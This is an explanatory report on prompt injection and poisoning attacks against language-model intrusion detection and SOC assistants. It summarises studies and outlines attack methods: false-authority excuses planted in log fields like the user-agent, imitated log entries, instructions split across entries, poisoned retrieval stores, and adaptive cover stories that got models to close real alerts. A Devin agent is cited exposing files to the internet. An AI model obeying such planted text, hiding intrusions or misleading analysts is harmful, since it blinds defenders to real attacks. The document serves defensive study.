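# Prompt Injection and Data Poisoning in Intrusion Detection Systems That Use Language Models

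## How language models are used in intrusion detection and what attackers can write into them

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) is software that watches network traffic for signs of attack and raises alerts. It usually runs on a router or an internet gateway, where it can monitor traffic from many machines. Host-based systems instead examine the logs of a single machine. The oldest designs compare traffic with signatures, or patterns of known attacks. Snort, which Martin Roesch developed in 1998, and the later Suricata work mainly this way. Zeek, a third open-source tool, records network events and runs detection scripts that its users write. Many enterprise platforms still build on these three tools, according to the survey *Network Intrusion Detection* (Feng and Sakurai, 2025).

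Signatures cannot catch an attack nobody has described yet, and someone has to keep them up to date. Researchers have therefore worked for more than two decades on detectors that learn from examples. The latest of these use large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Unlike earlier detectors, they can read logs and threat reports and explain a verdict in ordinary prose. But an intruder writes part of the text they read, and they may follow that text as an instruction, which earlier detectors could not do.

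### Flow records, logs and alerts

How much an intruder can write into a record depends on the kind of record. A flow record is a numerical summary of one network connection, with values such as duration, packet counts and flags. A log is a program's running list of events. A web server, for example, adds an entry for every request it receives. Each entry has labelled parts, called log fields, such as the requested web address or the name of the visitor's browser. Whoever sends the request often chooses the text in these fields.

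An alert is the detection system's own output. In a signature system, most of its wording comes from the rule's author. A typical Snort message is "MALWARE-CNC Harakit botnet traffic". Larger organisations gather logs and alerts in a security information and event management system (SIEM), which makes them searchable. The security operations centre (SOC) is the team that reviews the alerts and responds to incidents.

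### Four jobs for a language model

*Large Language Models for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2025) divides network intrusion detection into five stages, from data collection to incident response, and sorts the models' roles into processor, detector, explainer and controller. A slightly different division suits the study of attacks, because it groups roles by the effect a manipulated answer would have. In this division, a model may classify traffic, explain alerts and suggest fixes, triage or summarise logs, or act as an agent.

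The most direct use of a language model in intrusion detection is to put traffic measurements into a prompt and have the model classify them. *Proactive DDoS Detection and Mitigation in Decentralized Software-Defined Networking* (2025) describes a system that gives DeepSeek-v3, a general-purpose model, ten seconds of measurements from a network port and ten examples of normal traffic. The model answers 1 for a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines flood a target, or 0 for normal traffic.

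Accuracy is a weak reason to choose a language model for intrusion detection. *Lightweight LLMs for Network Attack Detection in IoT Networks* (2026) covers the Internet of Things (IoT), which includes connected cameras, light bulbs and industrial sensors. Its best small language model reached an F1 of 0.712, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. A random forest, a much older method that combines many decision trees, reached 0.716. Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) found a far wider gap in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*. On the same 499 connections, their language-model detector, RAG-IDS, scored 0.270 and XGBoost, another tree-based method, scored 0.678. The language model's appeal is that it explains its labels, and Apurba and colleagues recommend running it alongside a conventional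 classifier.

The second job is explaining alerts. *ChatIDS* (Jüttner, Grimmer and Buchmann, 2023), an early test for home networks, aims to help smart-home owners who cannot interpret a Snort message. It takes an alert from the router, removes device identifiers and network details, and sends it to ChatGPT among dummy alerts so that the outside service cannot be sure which alert is real. ChatGPT then writes a plain-language warning with steps to follow. Jüttner and colleagues tried 20 alerts and judged the descriptions good, but the countermeasures were often too general to follow and would not have removed the threat completely.

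An intruder can influence which alert ChatIDS receives but has little control over the wording of the prompt. The prompt template has slots for the alert message, the user and the device, and whoever wrote the detection rule also wrote the alert message. Even so, Jüttner and colleagues listed the external language model as a possible new attack surface.

ShieldGPT, another early system, covers DDoS attacks. According to *Detecting and Mitigating DDoS Attacks with AI* (2025), it classifies the attack and drafts rules for iptables, a Linux firewall tool. A bad explanation from either system would lead a defender to the wrong fix.

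Commercial products have concentrated on triage, which means deciding which alerts deserve attention. Microsoft Defender's Security Alert Triage Agent began with phishing reports and now, in preview, also handles some identity and cloud alerts. In Google's security operations product, Gemini summarizes each case and suggests how to resolve it, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini in Google SecOps overview*. If an attacker manipulates a triage verdict, the alert that would have exposed the intrusion could be closed.

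An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as running commands or changing settings. Google's Triage and Investigation agent carries out an investigation plan, gathers evidence and decides whether an alert is real. Google Cloud reports that the agent has investigated more than 5 million alerts and cuts a typical 30-minute manual analysis to 60 seconds. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* dates that figure to June 2026 and notes that analysts keep control of "critical, high-impact actions". Another feature, in preview, can help contain attacks. An intruder who can steer the model gains more as vendors automate more of the response.

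### Retrieval-augmented generation

Several of these systems depend on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents related to a query from a knowledge base and adds them to the model's prompt. In RAG-IDS, the knowledge base holds past connections with their correct labels, and the system handles each new connection in four steps.

1. Embed. The system starts from 83 columns of data about the connection, drops six that identify it, such as addresses and the time, and writes the remaining 77 numbers out as a description in words. An embedding model turns that description into an embedding, a list of numbers representing a text, so that similar texts lie close together.
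2. Search. The system looks for stored descriptions whose embeddings lie closest to the new one. A common measure of closeness for two embeddings a and b is their cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which equals 1 when both point in the same direction. RAG-IDS also runs a keyword search and merges the two rankings.
3. Add to the prompt. The best matches go into the prompt, labels included, next to the description of the new connection.
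4. Generate. The language model, in this case the small open model Mistral-7B, reads the whole prompt and produces a classification and an incident report.

*RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework* (Ikbarieh, Aryal and Gupta, 2025) examines an IoT system that works differently. A random forest first detects the attack. The system then fetches a short description of that attack type and the specifications of the affected device, such as its memory and operating system. ChatGPT-5 Thinking uses both to explain the traffic and propose a fix that the device can run. Because the language model does not decide whether an attack took place, a corrupted knowledge base could make the advice wrong without suppressing the alarm.

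RAG lets a team update the information a model uses without retraining it, and makes the model less likely to invent facts. But the model's answers then depend on the stored texts. *PoisonedRAG*, a study of question-answering systems, showed that an attacker could control the answer to a chosen question by planting a handful of texts among millions.

### Why data can act as instructions

A language model receives instructions and data together, whereas a well-built database program receives them separately. Software around the model joins the operator's instructions, the analyst's question, the retrieved documents and the log entries into one long text, which the model continues. Developers can put tags around the untrusted parts, but the tags are text too. How the model interprets them depends entirely on its training, and it was also trained to follow instructions wherever they appear in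 its input.

Prompt injection is text in the data a model reads that the model treats as an instruction. Early work assumed that the attacker was the person typing into the chatbot. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described the indirect form, in which the attacker places text where an application will later pick it up, without ever talking to the model. They demonstrated it on Bing's chatbot and on code-completion tools, and compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running a stranger's program.

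Greshake and colleagues also distinguish passive from active delivery. In passive delivery, the attacker plants text on a web page or in a code repository and waits for a search to retrieve it. In active delivery, the attacker sends the text to the victim, for example in an email that an automated assistant will process. Injection through security logs is a form of active delivery, and an even easier one. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that defenders record hostile requests on purpose, so text in an attacker's request reaches the model through the log.

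Poisoning corrupts the data a system relies on, and the corrupted data need not contain any instruction. Apurba and colleagues cite a definition from the US standards agency NIST that covers crafted samples in either training data or the data a model consults in use. The two kinds require different access for the attacker and different repairs by the defender. Knowledge-base poisoning means adding or altering stored documents so that retrieval misleads the model. For example, an attacker could add an attack record with the label "benign", and deleting that record would end the effect. Training-data poisoning means adding false examples to training data so that the model learns an error the attacker chose. Feng and Sakurai describe how engineers usually adapt a model to intrusion detection, by showing it pairs of inputs and correct answers, such as a flow record and the label "port scan",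 and adjusting it until its answers match. False pairs shape the model in the same way as true ones, and removing them from the data afterwards does not undo the training.

The categories can overlap. For example, an attacker with write access to a knowledge base can deliver a prompt injection by putting an instruction in one of its documents.

### Entry points and the access they require

The access that an attacker needs varies greatly from one entry point to another.

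| Entry point | What the attacker supplies | Access required | Resulting attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log fields | Text in a web address, browser name, domain-name query or attempted username | The ability to send traffic to a public service | Prompt injection |
| Tool outputs | Text in error messages, responses from outside services, or output from software components | Often only an ordinary user's input that triggers an error; otherwise control of the outside service or component | Prompt injection against an agent |
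| Knowledge base | New or altered reference documents | Write access to the store, or influence over a feed that fills it | Knowledge-base poisoning, or prompt injection through a stored document |
| Training data | False examples or labels | Influence over the data that engineers use to train the model | Training-data poisoning |

Sending traffic and writing to storage are less separate than they appear in the table. Apurba and colleagues note that a knowledge base may take in outside threat-intelligence feeds, collections shared by several security teams, or the output of automated pipelines. An attacker who can influence one of those sources has a form of write access without breaking into the store.

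Tool outputs can be almost as open to attackers as log fields. *LogJack* (2026), a benchmark for agents that debug cloud systems, relies on the fact that error messages tend to repeat the input that caused the error, so anyone who can make an application fail can put text in front of the agent. Sieve, the tool in *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026), gives a language model sample lines from a log, prompts it to write a program that searches the log, and runs the program. Someone who can write to that log could try to influence the program through the samples.

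Purely numerical flow records cannot carry an instruction, because packet counts and durations contain no sentences. When a system converts these records to text for a language model, the defender's software supplies the words, so the attacker controls only the quantities. Tree-based detectors, such as those in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026), use the numbers directly. Prompt injection against a flow classifier therefore requires a text field in the record or a retrieved document.

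A sender can still try to mislead the classifier through the numbers alone, which is called evasion and requires no text. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, Li (2026) separated the values that a sender sets directly, such as the number of bytes sent, from those that the other end or the network determines, such as the size of the reply. In one IoT dataset, the sender directly controlled 27 of 83 values. Li altered only values under the sender's direct control, tuned the changes against a local XGBoost model, and then tested the altered records on seven language models without querying them beforehand.

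The language models were 7.2 times as vulnerable as LightGBM, a tree-based detector, on the IoT data and 1.4 times as vulnerable on another dataset. They were about equally vulnerable on two more and less vulnerable on a fifth. Li did not check that every altered record corresponds to traffic someone could send. Some changes may imply fractions of a packet or stop the attack they are meant to hide from working, so the figures probably overstate what an intruder could do on a live network.

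### One hostile request, from the network to the prompt

Suppose an intruder is probing an online shop for SQL injection, a flaw that lets a visitor insert database commands into a web address or form. The intruder sends a web request whose address contains a fragment of a database command. The request's user-agent field, which normally gives the browser's name and version, contains a sentence addressed to a language model, perhaps a false claim that the security team has approved this activity. The web server accepts the field because the standard allows almost any text there.

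The request produces two records. A sensor at the gateway creates a flow record showing, say, a connection of a fifth of a second with six packets in one direction and five in the other. The intruder's sentence only increases the byte count in this record. The web server's log entry contains the time, the sender's network address, the web address with the database fragment, and the user-agent field with the whole sentence. The SIEM collects this entry along with thousands of others.

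Later, an analyst asks an assistant to review recent events. The assistant's software fetches a batch of entries from the SIEM and prepares the prompt. In the simplest set-up that Pandey and Bhujang tested, the software writes each entry as a row of field names and values and places the rows after a short description of the model's role. The prompt now contains both the evidence of the attack and the sentence meant to excuse it, all as plain text. The model must use the evidence and disregard the excuse. If it fails, it may label the request benign, leave it out of a summary or advise that no action is necessary.

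The intruder did not need a password, access to the internal network or the ability to edit the log afterwards. Pandey and Bhujang assume that the attacker knows a language model is in use somewhere but does not know the wording of its prompt. The attack can fail, because a real logging system may shorten or rewrite long fields before they reach the model. Whether the sentence reaches the model also depends on the type of system. A classifier that receives only flow records would not receive the sentence, and ChatIDS would receive only the name of the rule that fired. An agent of the kind in *LogJack* would receive it if the request crashed the shop's software and the error message quoted it.

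### How studies measure detection and attacks

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor measure of a detector when attacks are rare. In CIC-UNSW-NB15, the benchmark that Apurba and colleagues use, 97.47% of connections are benign, so a program that always answers "benign" is 97.47% accurate but detects no attacks.

Macro-F1 exposes such a program. For each class of traffic, precision is the share of the detector's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's true members that it finds. The F1 score combines them:

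F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all traffic classes equally, so each rare attack class counts as much as normal traffic. The always-benign program has a precision of 0.9747 and a recall of 1 on benign traffic, which gives an F1 of about 0.987. It scores 0 on each of the nine attack classes, so its macro-F1 over the ten classes is 0.0987. Apurba and colleagues trained a neural network that ended up labelling all traffic benign, and it had the same macro-F1.

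The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that a detector wrongly flags. A rate of 1% sounds low. Take a network with a million connections a day, of which 100 belong to attacks:

- harmless connections: 1,000,000 − 100 = 999,900
- false alarms at 1%: 999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 9,999
- real alarms, if the detector misses nothing: 100

Only about one alarm in a hundred is real. If each manual analysis takes 30 minutes, Google's figure, the day's alarms would take roughly 5,000 hours, which explains much of the demand for automated triage. Benchmarks can obscure this problem because attacks make up so much of their data. With the mix in CIC-UNSW-NB15, the same perfect recall and 1% false alarm rate would make about 72% of alarms real.

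Attacks on these systems are usually measured by the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Studies define this rate differently, which changes the result. Li counts only records that the model classified correctly before alteration, and measures the share it then gets wrong. Pandey and Bhujang count all malicious log entries and measure the share of resulting outputs that serve the attacker, which for classification means the label "benign". Suppose a model already misses 20 of 100 attacks, and a manipulation hides 40 more. By Li's method, the success rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%. By Pandey and Bhujang's, it is 60 out of 100, or 60%, because it includes the 20 attacks that the model would have missed anyway.

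## Instructions hidden in log fields: a test across three analyst tasks

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, May 2026) measured how often a model accepts an excuse hidden in a log field, such as the browser name. The attacker in the study can only send traffic, so the attack text has to travel in those fields.

The tests used gpt-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, as the analyst. Pandey and Bhujang generated the logs themselves, basing the field layout and attack categories on two public intrusion datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and UNSW-NB15. They tested every combination of four types of injected text, four prompt designs and three tasks, for a total of 48 conditions with 120 malicious log entries each.

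### Attack texts, prompts and tasks

The four types of text try to mislead the model in different ways:

- A direct override orders the model to drop its instructions and give the answer the attacker wants.
- False authority presents the text as the word of someone entitled to decide, such as a security team that has already approved the activity. Pandey and Bhujang call this a persona hijack.
- Imitated log structure copies the format of the log, so that part of the attacker's text looks like a separate entry or a note from the logging system. Their name for it is context manipulation.
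- Disguised encoding writes an instruction in another form, such as encoded characters, to get past filters that search for plain words. The model has to decode the text before it can act on it.

The three tasks are ones a SOC might give an assistant: label a log entry as malicious or benign, summarise an incident, and recommend a fix. All the defences are changes to the prompt. Naive prompting, which has no protection, is the baseline. The two protected designs that matter most for the results are structured prompting, which separates the log data from the instructions, and constrained output, which restricts the model's answer to a fixed form.

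| Injected text | Task | Prompt | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override | Labelling | All four designs | 0% |
| False authority | Labelling | Naive | 68% |
| Imitated log structure | Summary | Naive | 96% |
| Imitated log structure | Summary | Constrained output | 38% |
| Average of all four types | All three tasks | Naive | 26.6% |
| Average of all four types | All three tasks | Strongest defence | 11.8% |

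### Why overrides failed and false authority worked

Direct overrides never changed a label, whichever prompt the model received. This is probably due largely to the choice of model, GPT‑4o mini. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024), it was the first model in the company's API to use an instruction hierarchy, a training method that teaches a model which instructions to follow when they conflict. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in retrieved data.

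The training does not make overrides impossible. A security researcher concluded that system instructions were "still not a security boundary" in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*, a post on the blog Embrace The Red from the month of the model's release. The zero success rate therefore applies only to the override texts that Pandey and Bhujang tried. A text that worked 2.5% of the time would still fail on all 120 entries in about one test out of twenty.

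False authority avoids the conflict that the instruction hierarchy is meant to settle, because the text can make a false claim without giving an order. For example, it can claim that the security team scheduled the activity. A human analyst would also close the alert if that were true, but would look for the approval somewhere other than in the suspect's browser name. The model can't look elsewhere because it has only the prompt, which contains the false approval.

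Research on how models identify who is speaking helps explain why such claims influence them. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity to find out which speaker a model associates with a passage. Models associated text written in the style of a trusted source with that source, even when the tags around it identified a different one. One attack inserted forged passages that resembled the model's own reasoning. Rewriting these passages in a neutral style while keeping the same argument cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 10%. Labelling a log field as untrusted therefore helps only to the extent that the model relies on the label more than on the style of the text.

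Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, distinguish cues in a passage's content from cues in the formatting around it. After they trained one open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to resist misleading content, it resisted new examples but remained vulnerable to most forged formatting. Training against forged formatting gave no protection against misleading content. Misleading content and forged formatting correspond loosely to false authority and imitated log structure, which suggests that a defence against one may not stop the other. The match is loose because the forged formatting in their tests imitated chat markers, whereas Pandey and Bhujang's attack imitates a log.

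The contrast between orders and excuses also appears in malware analysis. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) added text to programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly identified as malicious. Override phrases changed none of 35 verdicts to benign, while a false story that the program belonged to a security product changed 30.

### Summaries fail more often than labels

Summarization was the most vulnerable of the three tasks. A label leaves little room for partial success, because the model has two possible answers and the attacker needs one of them. A summary can help the attacker in many ways, such as by omitting the attack, describing it as routine, or repeating a false explanation. The attacker's text can also influence which events the model includes.

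Summarising also involves repeating what the log contains, so injected text can mislead the analyst even when the model does only what the analyst asked. Suppose the text imitates a later entry recording that the security team investigated the request and closed the case. An accurate summary of the log would then report an investigation that never happened.

It is unclear exactly how much riskier summaries are, because the 96% and the 68% come from different types of attack text and the two tasks need different definitions of success. A summary that plays down an attack may count as a failure even though a careful reader would still notice the problem, while a false "benign" label could close the alert outright.

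To catch these attacks, a SOC might scan the model's answers for the word "benign" and send any matches to a person. This could work for labelling, where a successful attack has to produce the word, although the scan would also flag every correct "benign" label. A corrupted summary need not contain the word, so the scan would miss most failures in summaries. It could also flag a sound summary that describes unrelated traffic as benign.

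More generally, omissions are hard to detect because a checker that compares each statement in a summary with the log has "no output span to verify" for an omitted fact (*COVERAGE-TRACE*, 2026). *COVERAGE-TRACE* proposes replacing one fact in the source with a plausible alternative and measuring how much the change affects the probability that a model assigns to the same summary. A small effect suggests that the summary left the fact out. A SOC would still need to know which facts to test, and in an intrusion the important fact may be one that nobody has noticed yet.

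### What the prompt-level defences changed

The strongest defence more than halved the average success rate, but the average is a poor guide to risk. It covers twelve combinations of attack and task for each prompt, and an attacker can choose the ones that work. Under naive prompting, false authority against labels and imitated structure against summaries together account for about half of the total, while overrides against labels contribute nothing. For a SOC that uses the assistant mainly for summaries, the more relevant figure is the 38% success rate that remained under constrained output, which is more than three times the lowest average.

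False-authority attacks succeeded 33% of the time under constrained output and 15% under structured prompting. With 120 entries in each condition, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The results probably differ because the two defences act at different points. Constrained output restricts what the model may write, so it can stop the model from adding an attacker's message to its answer, but it cannot stop the model from wrongly choosing "benign", which has to remain a permitted label. Structured prompting acts earlier, when the model interprets the injected claim. A fixed answer format may also leave the model less room to compare the claim with the other evidence before it answers, although the experiment does not isolate that effect.

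Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, found the same weakness in systems that sort news articles and film reviews. These systems could return only labels from a fixed list, so the attacker chose a wrong label from that list. In the news test, the researchers added a note claiming that editors had already verified the wrong topic. On gpt-6-luna, a current OpenAI model, the note changed the answer for 114 of 189 articles, or 60%. Adding a sentence saying the label was certain raised the rate to 99%.

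That extra sentence also defeated the common safeguard of sending low-confidence answers to a person. Yao and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that about 5% of normal answers would raise an alarm. Across three language models, the alarm missed 95% to 100% of the wrong answers caused by the more confident note. Asking a second language model did not help either, because it chose the same wrong label in 99% to 100% of cases.

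Detailed rules helped. Yao and colleagues put markers around the article and told the model to treat everything between them as data and follow no instructions found there. When these rules were in the system message, the part of a request where developers put their instructions, the success rate of the more confident note fell to between 1% and 3%. When the same rules came after the question, the rate on one model was 33%. A short warning that the article was untrusted did not stop the attack.

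The results support structured prompting over limits on the output and show that its effect depends on where the rules are placed. They do not show that a SOC could expect a rate as low as 1%. A model can decide whether an article is about sport without judging who approved it, but an approval or a maintenance window in a security log can be a real reason to close an alert, so the model cannot simply ignore all such claims.

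### A simulated analyst that predicted the opposite

Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst, a program that gives predictable answers without calling a language model. This makes tests cheap and repeatable. The simulation predicted that direct overrides would succeed 92% of the time, but their success rate against the real model was 0%.

A simulation of this kind can reproduce only what its designers assume about models. The assumption that a model will obey an override was once reasonable. As Edelman and colleagues explain, developers trained early language models to follow instructions but not to choose between instructions from different sources. Developers have since trained models to resist obvious overrides, so a test based on the older behaviour can lead a security team to choose the wrong defence. For example, if the team added a filter for phrases that tell the model to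 ignore its instructions, the simulation would show a large improvement. With gpt-4o-mini, the filter would block an attack that already failed on the labelling task but could let a polite false approval through.

The simulation is still useful for checking the surrounding software, such as whether injected text reaches the right field and whether the scoring code works. Pandey and Bhujang include it for that purpose and recommend new tests on a real model whenever the model or the prompt changes. Their own figures will also become outdated. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would retire gpt-4o-mini, the model they tested, and will shut it down on January 14, 2027. The recommended replacement, gpt-6-luna, accepted the false editors' note in 60% of cases, so switching to it will not remove the weakness to false authority.

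### The missing baseline

Pandey and Bhujang do not report how gpt-4o-mini handled the same malicious entries without injected text. Their 68% success rate includes any attacks the model would have missed anyway, so it is only an upper limit on the share the injection concealed.

The direct-override results provide a partial substitute. If the model often mistook these entries for harmless traffic, it should have labelled some of them "benign" even when the override failed, but it labelled none that way. This suggests that the baseline rate of mislabelling was low and that false authority caused most of the 68%. The evidence is indirect, because a crude override may look suspicious and make the model more likely to call an entry malicious. The labelling results also don't show how often the model's summaries would have left out an attack without manipulation.

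Other studies show why it is not safe to assume a low baseline. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, gave five leading models audit logs with no injected text. The models often reported harmless activity as an attack. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, found the opposite problem in a simulated company network, where earlier detection stages had found 39 attacks and passed the alerts to a language model. Without any injected text, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite closed every alert for 17 of those attacks, and Gemini 4 did so for 12.

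Canale then measured how many more cases an attacker could conceal. Without any attack, Flash-lite had already closed 19 of the 46 cases available for the test. With up to eight attempts per case, the attacker concealed 56% of the remaining 27, or about 15. Pandey and Bhujang's method of counting would include the first 19 and give a success rate of about 74%, of which 41 points required no attack. A simple remedy is to run every entry with and without the injected text and count only the answers that change, though this roughly doubles the number of model calls.

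### How far the results carry over to a working SOC

The attack texts were fixed, so an attacker who can learn from failure might do better. Canale compared fixed and adaptive attacks. The fixed instructions rarely worked, making flash-lite close one additional case and Gemini 4 none. In the adaptive test, a second language model wrote the attack text, was told only whether the alert had closed, and tried again. Its success rate against flash-lite rose from 22% on the first attempt to 56% within eight. Against Gemini 4, it succeeded in 17% of the remaining cases on the first attempt, and three more attempts produced no further successes.

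The successful texts were cover stories, such as a claim that engineers had authorised a tool for an urgent repair. They resemble Pandey and Bhujang's false authority, and they worked even though Canale had told the models to treat every field as untrusted data. An outside attacker may not have the same opportunity to improve a text, because a SOC does not normally tell an intruder which alerts it has closed. The attacker could test texts on a similar model or watch for signs that the SOC was responding, but each attempt could leave another record.

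Pandey and Bhujang count log entries, but an intrusion usually produces several, so the share of intrusions missed may differ from the share of entries mislabeled. If three entries each had an independent 68% chance of receiving a false label, all three would receive one only 31% of the time. The real figure could be higher, because text that works on one entry is likely to work on similar ones. Rules and detectors outside the language model may also raise alerts. In Canale's test without injected text, flash-lite closed 53% of the alerts that showed an attack, but it closed every alert for only 44% of the detected attacks.

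Pandey and Bhujang also scored entries one at a time, but a summary often covers a batch. In Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*, five small open models summarised web logs. One browser-name field contained an instruction meant to make the summary direct the analyst to the attacker's email address. The attack succeeded in 60.4% of runs with 10 logs in the store and in none with 50, although the hostile entry still reached the model every time.

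A rate measured on single entries may therefore overstate the danger to a summary of a busy day. It may be more accurate for a small organisation with little traffic, or for an analyst who asks about one suspicious address. A larger batch is not a dependable defence, because analysts narrow their searches to the most suspicious records, which are likely to include the attacker's entries.

The synthetic logs leave out some conditions that would hinder an attacker, such as the shortening of long fields, and some that would help. Real logs contain legitimate approvals, odd software names and automated messages, among which a false note may stand out less. The experiment covered only the model's written answer, so it does not show what would happen if the assistant could change a firewall or delete a file. It also does not show how much the rates would differ between models.

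Scoring entries one at a time also excludes attacks that spread an instruction over several requests, so that no single entry contains all of it. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) included such attacks in their tests in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*.

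## Instructions split across log entries or retrieved from storage: two larger tests

Karanjai and colleagues built a benchmark called LogInject, which contains 12,847 log entries. One in five of these, 2,569 in all, carries injected text. They tested three production models, meaning models already in commercial use, against attacks with four goals:

- Concealing activity, so that the model leaves an intrusion out of its answer or calls it harmless.
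- Creating false positives, so that analysts spend time on an attack that never happened.
- Extracting information, so that data from the logs ends up where the attacker can read it.
- Hijacking the output, so that the attacker dictates what the analyst reads.

With no defences in place, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average across the three models, and 88.2% at most.

### How injected text waits in storage

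The SIEM may keep a hostile log entry for months before an analyst's question brings it into the prompt. Karanjai and colleagues call this passive prompt injection because the text has no effect until then, although it still counts as active delivery under Greshake and colleagues' definition.

The delay makes some checks useless. A filter that examines only the analyst's question misses the attack, because the hostile text arrives from storage. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) adds that a single stored document can affect every user whose question retrieves it. A SOC can't simply delete suspicious entries, because they may be the only evidence of the intrusion.

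The attacker also has to work without knowing what the analyst will ask. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) identifies retrieval as the main bottleneck for indirect injection and overcomes it by adding a short piece of text designed only to match likely questions.

### Why a filter can miss a split instruction

A simple, stateless injection filter scores each log entry without considering earlier ones and blocks any that look like an instruction. To get past such filters, Karanjai and colleagues split the injected text across several entries, a technique they call Context Stitching. Each fragment can look harmless alone, but the language model receives the entries in one prompt and can connect them. These attacks succeeded 76.4% of the time, 7 points below the baseline average, so splitting the text appears to reduce the success rate only slightly.

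Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, describe a documented attack of the same type on Devin, an agent that writes software. One web page led Devin to start a local web server that offered its files, then visit a second page, which led it to open the server to the internet. Programmers often start local servers, so a check of the first page alone might not flag anything suspicious. Chang and colleagues point out that a defence may have to link information across sources and remember earlier inputs to catch such an attack.

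Checking combinations of log entries for split instructions is difficult. A batch of 1,000 entries contains 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million groups of three, too many for a filter to score one by one. The filter could group entries by sender, but an attacker can use several network addresses. It could also scan the whole batch as one text, but the commands, approvals and error messages common in real logs might set off false alarms.

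Retrieval sometimes makes a split attack less likely to succeed, because every essential fragment has to reach the model. If a search returned each of three fragments with an independent probability of 80%, all three would arrive only 51% of the time. The attack is more likely to succeed when the fragments resemble each other, since a search is then likely to return them together. An assistant that summarises everything from the past hour would receive all the fragments logged in that time.

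### What the layered defence achieved

Karanjai and colleagues combined three layers of defence. Input filtering looks for injected text before the model reads it, prompt hardening strengthens the instructions given to the model, and output validation checks the answer. Together the layers reduced successful attacks by 90.4%, but 8.4% of attacks still succeeded.

These two figures indicate which baseline the reduction refers to. A 90.4% reduction leaves 9.6% of the original rate, so:

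baseline = 8.4% / (1 − 0.904) = 87.5%

The same reduction would leave 8.0% if applied to the 83.4% average, and 8.5% if applied to the 88.2% maximum. The second result agrees with 8.4%, allowing for rounding, so the reduction most likely refers to the maximum. It may differ for the models or attacks that started lower.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work through a command line and found an average attack success rate of 19.6%. It then tested defences on a harder subset of attacks and tasks, where the undefended rate was 58.2%. Explicit instructions to resist injection lowered that rate to 14.3%, a reduction of 75%. Comparing 14.3% with the 19.6% average would understate the reduction as 27%, because that average was not limited to the harder subset.

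The LogInject result is for three layers combined, so it does not show how much each contributed, and the layers may catch many of the same attacks. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026) gives separate figures for a different two-layer defence, tested on alerts from Wazuh, an open-source security monitoring platform. A filter with fixed rules caught 3 of 20 injections, and a second layer, which judged the meaning of the text, caught 18 of the 20. The filter therefore caught at most two injections that the second layer missed. With only 20 attempts, the second layer's true detection rate could plausibly be between 68% and 99%.

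Fewer successful attacks are also of little use if the assistant stops doing its job. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DefenseComposer*, combined defences for agents that handle banking, travel and office tasks:

| Defences | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 80.0% |
| A combination of two | 0.4% | 77.5% |
| A combination of four | 0.0% | 5.0% |

With four defences, most failures on harmless tasks came from the defences interfering with one another. For example, one reworded text that another needed in its original form. The combinations of four and two defences have none in common, so the table compares two separate designs. When Chen and colleagues tailored attacks to each combination, 8.0% succeeded in each case.

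For a log assistant, the 8.4% that remained should be read alongside a measure of how well the protected model still reports real attacks, because a filter that deletes every suspicious field would stop many injections but might also remove evidence the analyst needs. Karanjai and colleagues recommend that humans continue to oversee critical security decisions. System design can further limit what a misled model can do.

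### Nine conditions in *The blind sentinel*

Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested the retrieval step directly, using a RAG system with five small open models. In every run, the analyst asked for a summary of the past 24 hours' authentication anomalies and directory traversal, which is an attempt to reach files outside the folder that a web server is meant to share. The summary directed the analyst to the attacker's email address in 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1%).

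The nine conditions combined three store sizes with three ways of planting the text. The attacker planted a single hostile entry, several hostile entries, or one disguised with security terms that matched the analyst's question.

| Hostile text | 10 logs | 50 logs | 100 logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single entry | 60.4% | 0% | 0%, never retrieved |
| Repeated entries | 13.6% | 14.0% | 1.2% |
| Disguised entry | 55.6% | 0%, never retrieved | 0% |

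Each condition had 250 runs, so the single and disguised entries among 10 logs account for 290 of the 362 successes. Repetition reduced the attack's success rate among 10 logs, perhaps because the models treated the repeated text as noise. Among 50 logs, repetition increased it, and only the repeated entries succeeded.

The four zero results have two causes. In two conditions, the search never returned the hostile entry, so the model never received it. In the other two, the model received the entry every time but did not follow its instructions. Emerging Evaluations Project added a measure of retrieval because an earlier version of the experiment could not distinguish these cases.

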